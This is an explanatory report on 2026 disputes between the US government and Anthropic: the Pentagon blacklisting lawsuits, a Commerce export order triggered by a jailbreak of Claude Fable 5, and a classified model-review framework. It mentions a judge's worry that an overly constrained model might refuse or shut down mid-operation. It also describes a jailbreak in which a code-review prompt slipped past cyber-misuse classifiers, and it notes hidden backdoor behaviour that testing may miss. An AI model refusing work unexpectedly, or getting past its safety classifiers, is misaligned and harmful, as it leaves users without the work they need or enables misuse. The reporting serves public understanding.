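Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation as of the morning of 27 February, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. She rejected "the Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the administration appealed in April but was complying in the meantime. The conservative magazine called the designation "plain old bullying".

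The final ruling, on 27 August, rests first on the First Amendment. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

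Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the company's risk level rose because it used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation. This argument has some support, because Hegseth made the threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract terms.

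Lin answered that the dispute had been in the news for weeks before Hegseth made the threat, and that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern during the two years in which the same limits applied. Lin also pointed out that the government had told the court Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, and the refusal to sign can't explain the designation.

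The Pentagon's technical case had also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot reach it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. A week later Michael discussed only the danger of future updates. Lin noted in the order that the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that testing may miss a hidden behaviour, but that is equally true of models from companies the Pentagon trusts. The only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism.

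Anthropic also won on procedure. Lin ruled that, because there was no emergency, the Fifth Amendment required the government to tell the company its concerns and let it respond before acting. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Giving Anthropic that chance to respond could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access in a single exchange of letters.

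The Pentagon had skipped other steps too. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that no such measure was available but did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

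Officials' later behaviour made their stated fear harder to believe. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed several agencies on it. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. These decisions may have been sensible, since Mythos could find flaws in the government's own software. But an agency would not normally run a company's software on its networks if it expected the company to sabotage that software.

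Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers under *Youngstown*, because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing. She also dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. At the July hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

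### The D.C. Circuit and the case for deference

On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order, in which the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. The judges decided who should bear the risk while the case went on and left the main legal questions open.

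The judges disagreed at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas said a model might behave in ways the government did not want, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson was unconvinced and said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

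Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. It treats the case as a decision to keep one product out of the Pentagon's supply chain after its maker refused to relax contractual limits. In the majority's view, the defence secretary is responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

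That danger is real for any model trained to refuse some requests, whether or not Anthropic has a remote switch. It is less clear that the law was meant to address it. A model that fails because its maker has openly limited it is unreliable, which is a different problem from sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress's own words described other threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

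Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, and it contradicts her remarks in May, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. The government made this point to the D.C. Circuit in September, arguing that the designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts' conclusions about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations in the same week after the same quarrel, but one court found unlawful retaliation and the other found a reasonable judgment about risk. Lin required the government to prove its account of its motives, while the appeals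 court gave more weight to the secretary's judgment about military needs.

For now, each ruling applies only to its own designation. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban across civilian agencies and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Because Hegseth could use either law to keep Anthropic out of military work, the company had to defeat both designations to get back in.

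Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not announced a decision by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

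### The rivals that accepted

The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Axios reported that other model-makers accepted the all-lawful-use standard. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to it for classified work by then. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban, and Google reportedly signed a classified agreement on similar terms in April.

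OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits but had protected them differently. Its contract allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". A clause that follows existing law adds little protection, because that law allows so much surveillance.

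But OpenAI's arrangement, as the company described it, gave it more practical ability to block a military use than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI controlled its own filters and could stop a request, while Anthropic could only point to a clause in its contract. If the Pentagon's main fear had been a supplier interfering in the middle of an operation, OpenAI's terms should have worried it at least as much. Two other explanations fit the contracts and have little to do with sabotage. Officials may have cared more about the principle that the law alone sets the limits, which OpenAI accepted in writing, or they may have wanted to make an example of the company that had argued with them in public.

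One company's refusal is therefore a weak check when its competitors sell something similar. It can slow an agency down while staff replace the software, and it can start a public argument. In this case it also led to a lawsuit that put the Pentagon's internal memorandum and emails on the public record. But it cannot prevent the use itself, and refusing harms the company. The check would be stronger if several developers insisted on the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms or soon would.

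### AI in the Iran war and the strike on Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict and maintains that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported. The best known of these tools is Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners may have studied many of those targets for months, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

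One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly still ran on Claude, because the ban had given the Pentagon six months to replace it. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026). That is consistent with Anthropic's evidence in court that it cannot see how the military uses its models.

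It remains unclear whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, repeated an error already in a database, or had no part in the mistake. If a model misread an image, the Pentagon needs better testing, but if staff approved an old target list without checking it, a better model would not have helped. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

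Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the strike if a person approved it, because the only weapons they covered were those that act without human involvement. They also would not have required anyone to check the target more carefully. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent the winter arguing over uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. The military was already using AI for targeting with human approval, and the contract left that use entirely to the military's own procedures.

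## The export order that took Fable 5 offline

The Pentagon's blacklisting cost Anthropic business, but most people outside the government could still use its models. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

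### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, ran with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests for help with hacking. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had warned the government of the launch several times and officials had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

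Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to hurt the company. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

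The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

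Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including those on its own staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, and under the export statute a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Permanent residents don't count as foreign under the rules, so to block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know their immigration status as well as their citizenship.

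Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after that. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

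In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company announced a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
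- It will set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of the promises continued nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic did not say which of them, if any, the department had made a condition of lifting the order. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order Trump had issued on 2 June provided only for voluntary review of new models.

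### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and imposed export controls only after it refused. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

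Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5 make that fear understandable. The company says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, restricted by safeguards, so a large enough gap in the safeguards would let anyone with an account use those abilities.

Anthropic said the hole was tiny. According to its 12 June statement, the technique was essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws, and it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Later tests showed that much weaker models could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

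Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers bypassed the block only on requests within this margin.

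Anthropic's account shifted a little. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, the company said in June that its safeguards had stopped the researchers from generating working exploit code, but the account of 30 June includes the one demonstration. A demonstration may fall well short of a usable weapon, but officials had some reason to want more than the company's first assurances.

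Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

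The tests on weaker models settle what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, but not what a skilled attacker could have got with the same technique. A prompt that gets past a filter on an easy task might also get past it on a hard task that weaker models can't do. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks separates these questions. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low for taking the user beyond existing tools and, if it was as simple as Anthropic says, rather high for ease of use. The dispute is about how many kinds of attack it works for. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.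 Lutnick's letter contained no specific evidence to the contrary, so Anthropic's account is better supported on the public record.

### The law, link by link

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports with both civilian and military uses. Under it the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules on who needs a licence for what. For Lutnick's order to be lawful in full, four things had to be true:

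1. An AI model is the kind of item that the act covers.
2. BIS may impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter.
3. The two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allow a requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.
4. Letting a foreigner use the model is an export, even though the model stays on servers in the United States.

The act covers goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Model weights fit the last category best. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, and Trump's Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind that rule. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm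 Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

The use of a private letter is easier to defend. An is-informed letter tells a named company that it now needs an export licence, and it takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period of an ordinary rule. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

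That breadth is hard to justify under the provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22 concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing this, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. The government could answer that a list of countries is useless for an online service because a Russian agency can pose as a customer in Canada, but the agency could just as easily pose as a customer in Ohio or pay an American to pass on the answers.

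Section 4817(b)(1) provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The section helps the government by listing, as an example of an interim control, informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which by statute must include a public comment period. Government lawyers could cite the department's 2018 request for comments on a list of candidate fields that included AI, although asking about a whole field is much broader than identifying two products in it.

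The weakest part of the legal case for the order is the claim that using the model counts as exporting it. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. But a customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS also told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source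 code is transferred.

The government could respond that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review sees no good reason to treat the chance of distillation more strictly than the chance of such reverse engineering.

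Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Some individual answers, such as instructions for building an export-controlled hacking tool, might count as technology, and the customer plainly receives those. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreigner from every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

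In January 2026 the House passed a bill to close this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but it was still pending when Lutnick lifted the order. Its supporters believed BIS needed new authority, which is some evidence that BIS didn't already have it, though legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt. Even if enacted, the bill would address only remote use, and BIS would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

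### What a court could have reviewed

Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary, unexplained or beyond the agency's powers. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the export-control act from those provisions. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to overturn the order simply because BIS ignored the evidence or failed to explain why it spared similar models. The exemption also weakens the argument that no statute authorised the order. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so a challenger under the export act can't rely on that duty in the same way.

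A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example because officials were punishing its speech or gave it no chance to respond. It can also argue that the agency acted ultra vires, meaning wholly outside its powers. FedEx made this second claim against the Commerce Department's enforcement of the same act. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the claim but rejected it, because the department had not plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress. The Supreme Court in 2025 compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass. The argument that use is not export might win an ordinary case and still fail this test if a judge found the department's reading doubtful but not plainly wrong.

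Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who could no longer do their work, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asking the court to cancel the order. Legion argued that the government had exceeded both the export act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. The emergency powers act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable's answers. That argument was awkward because Lutnick had relied on the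 export act, which has no such limit.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. No judge has decided whether BIS can control the use of a model, and BIS could send the same letter again. Part of the problem was that the order ended before a court was likely to act. Even Judge Lin's quick injunction against the Pentagon's blacklisting took nine days longer than the export order lasted.

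### Pressure from experts and Congress

Within two days of the order, more than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter of 14 June asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories soon passed 100, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, because defenders had also lost access to the tool.

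On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether anyone had tested those models to the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June. A judge would have asked the same questions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but members of Congress can't compel a reply by letter.

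Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. Kessler's answer fairly describes how such letters normally work, but it is inadequate for § 4817(b)(1), which depends on an interagency process having identified the technology first.

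Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did judge the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, then either the department had other evidence or it acted before its testers had finished. Publishing the evaluation, with the dangerous details removed, would show which of these happened.

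Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal, and what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In the letter, they accepted that the government might have been responding to a real danger and called for a statute with clear standards.

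### Need, competence and even treatment

The case for acting was strongest on the Friday night, when officials had a credible company's report about a model that could be very dangerous without its safeguards and couldn't yet know how far the technique went. Pausing a three-day-old product for a weekend would have done little harm compared with an attack on a bank or a power grid. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic built a better classifier within three weeks, so a fix was possible.

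Whether Anthropic's refusal was unreasonable depends on what officials told it. If they spent Friday morning explaining the evidence, the company took a considerable risk by leaving the model up. But if their first clear demand was a 90-minute deadline with no details, officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people without knowing why. Even by the government's account, the company had less than a day. A complete shutdown became less necessary as testing went on, yet Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks after outside experts began to dispute the danger.

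As for competence, officials reportedly chose export controls because they were the fastest way to limit misuse. They were fast, but the order restricted access by nationality, while the danger, if there was one, came from a prompt that anybody could type. If Anthropic had been able to comply with the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The repair, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable harder to use for defence.

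Critics' strongest evidence of unequal treatment is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a control grounded in security would have applied across the industry. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. That answer is coherent, because a jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model, and the government could treat the most capable one differently even if the jailbreak had so far produced nothing special. The answer would be more convincing if the department had published the bar beforehand.

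Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product its customers were already using. Kessler's testimony suggests the two events may be connected, because he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios on the first weekend that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

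Hostility towards Anthropic may also have played a part. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and said it proved him right to blacklist the company. However, he did not issue it, and Commerce officials negotiated with Anthropic and lifted the controls in under three weeks, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to destroy the company. The record contains clearer evidence of haste and a poorly suited tool than of revenge, though the evaluation that might settle the matter is still secret.

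### What allied governments learned

Lutnick made no exception for allies. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights had given 18 close allies preferential access, but the June letter applied the same restrictions to a British government laboratory as to a Russian spy agency. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Washington can withdraw a model that foreigners use over the internet at any time, without notice, and that customers will usually have no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

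The immediate damage was modest. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software. They worry about what happens as hospitals, banks and cyber-defence teams come to rely on the best models. They compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and China and Russia invested in theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

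Copying that response would be much harder with AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, and the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year and may rise three-and-a-half-fold. They recommend that most states combine cheaper measures: negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, training and keeping skilled people, and open-weight models that a government can run on its own machines.

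The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which is why the five senators feared that the order would push customers towards Beijing. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown, though other news may have contributed. Chinese open-weight models also lag at the cyber tasks in question. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, through a simulated attack on a company network. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. A government that relies on such a model gives up some ability but has a copy that no licence requirement can switch off. A guarantee of access to the better American models would protect that government only if Washington were willing to honour it. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Fable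 with everyone else, even though it had helped Anthropic test the model's safeguards before the launch.

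## The unpublished framework for reviewing new models

Ten days before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, President Trump invited developers to let the government test their strongest models before release. The invitation was part of Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026. Officials finished the detailed rules, a seven-page "voluntary framework", by 1 August. They briefed selected companies on it but have refused to publish it.

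### What Trump ordered

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump cited only the president's general authority and no particular statute. Clause 3(a), in the section on new models, requires the security agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination, but must first consult several other officials, including the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

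The wording leaves it unclear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), interprets it to mean that the director designates individual models. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the director reports to Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in two courts when Trump signed the order.

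Under clause 3(b), developers may ask whether a model still in development is covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They may also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before it is released publicly.

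Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export order starkly contradicts this clause. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Trump had promised only that the order containing this clause would not create a licence, so officials remained free to stop a release by other means.

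Under clause 5(c), which is standard in executive orders, the order gives no one a right they could enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

Officials had considered other versions of the order in May. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, which is close to what Trump signed. The White House cyber office was also working on a requirement that the Pentagon safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, but the order doesn't include it. The policy writer Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that David Sacks fought the original version and won only a short delay and a shorter review period. The government has refused to release a draft dated 24 May, nine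 days before the signing.

### One model on its way to release

Suppose a company has built Heron, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Heron is closed, meaning that customers can use it but cannot download its weights.

The company first has to decide whether to approach the government. If officials did not brief it in August, it can read the order but not the framework. Semafor reported worries in the industry that such firms would stay away because they don't know enough about the review. The company also has to choose when to go. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to bring models that were nearly ready for release. That timing protects early research from interference, but any delay then holds up a product the company is about to sell. The largest developers had some say in these terms. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified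 Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft, asking to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

The NSA then scores Heron. A model's abilities depend partly on the tools and computing power around it. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation advised the government to review developers instead of single models in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). The company might object that the testers gave Heron tools its customers will never have. But it has no right to see the tests, and the order doesn't provide anyone to hear the objection.

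If Heron is covered, the review begins. Axios' sources said that the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, which makes it harder for one agency to dominate, but the company may not know whose agreement it needs. On paper, it doesn't need anyone's agreement, because the order gives officials access to the model but no veto, so the company could release Heron on day 31 regardless of what they found.

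Next, the company and the officials choose the trusted partners. A hospital they leave out has no right to notice or an explanation. In August, companies did not know whether foreign governments could qualify. The company then decides when to offer Heron to everyone, unless officials ask it to wait.

| Step | Who decides | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | The developer | None | Not needed |
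| Designation as a covered model | Director of the NSA | None: the tests and threshold are classified | None in the order |
| Government review | Several officials, with no single office in charge | A limit of 30 days | None: clause 5(c) bars a suit to enforce the limit |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and officials together | Only the general aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity | None, for the developer or for anyone left out |
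| Public release | The developer, subject to informal requests | None | None, unless officials issue a formal order |

The framework may fill some of these gaps, for example with an internal procedure for disputes, but developers would know this only if officials had told them.

### Approvals before there were rules

Officials were influencing releases before they had finished the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began the announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI added that it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

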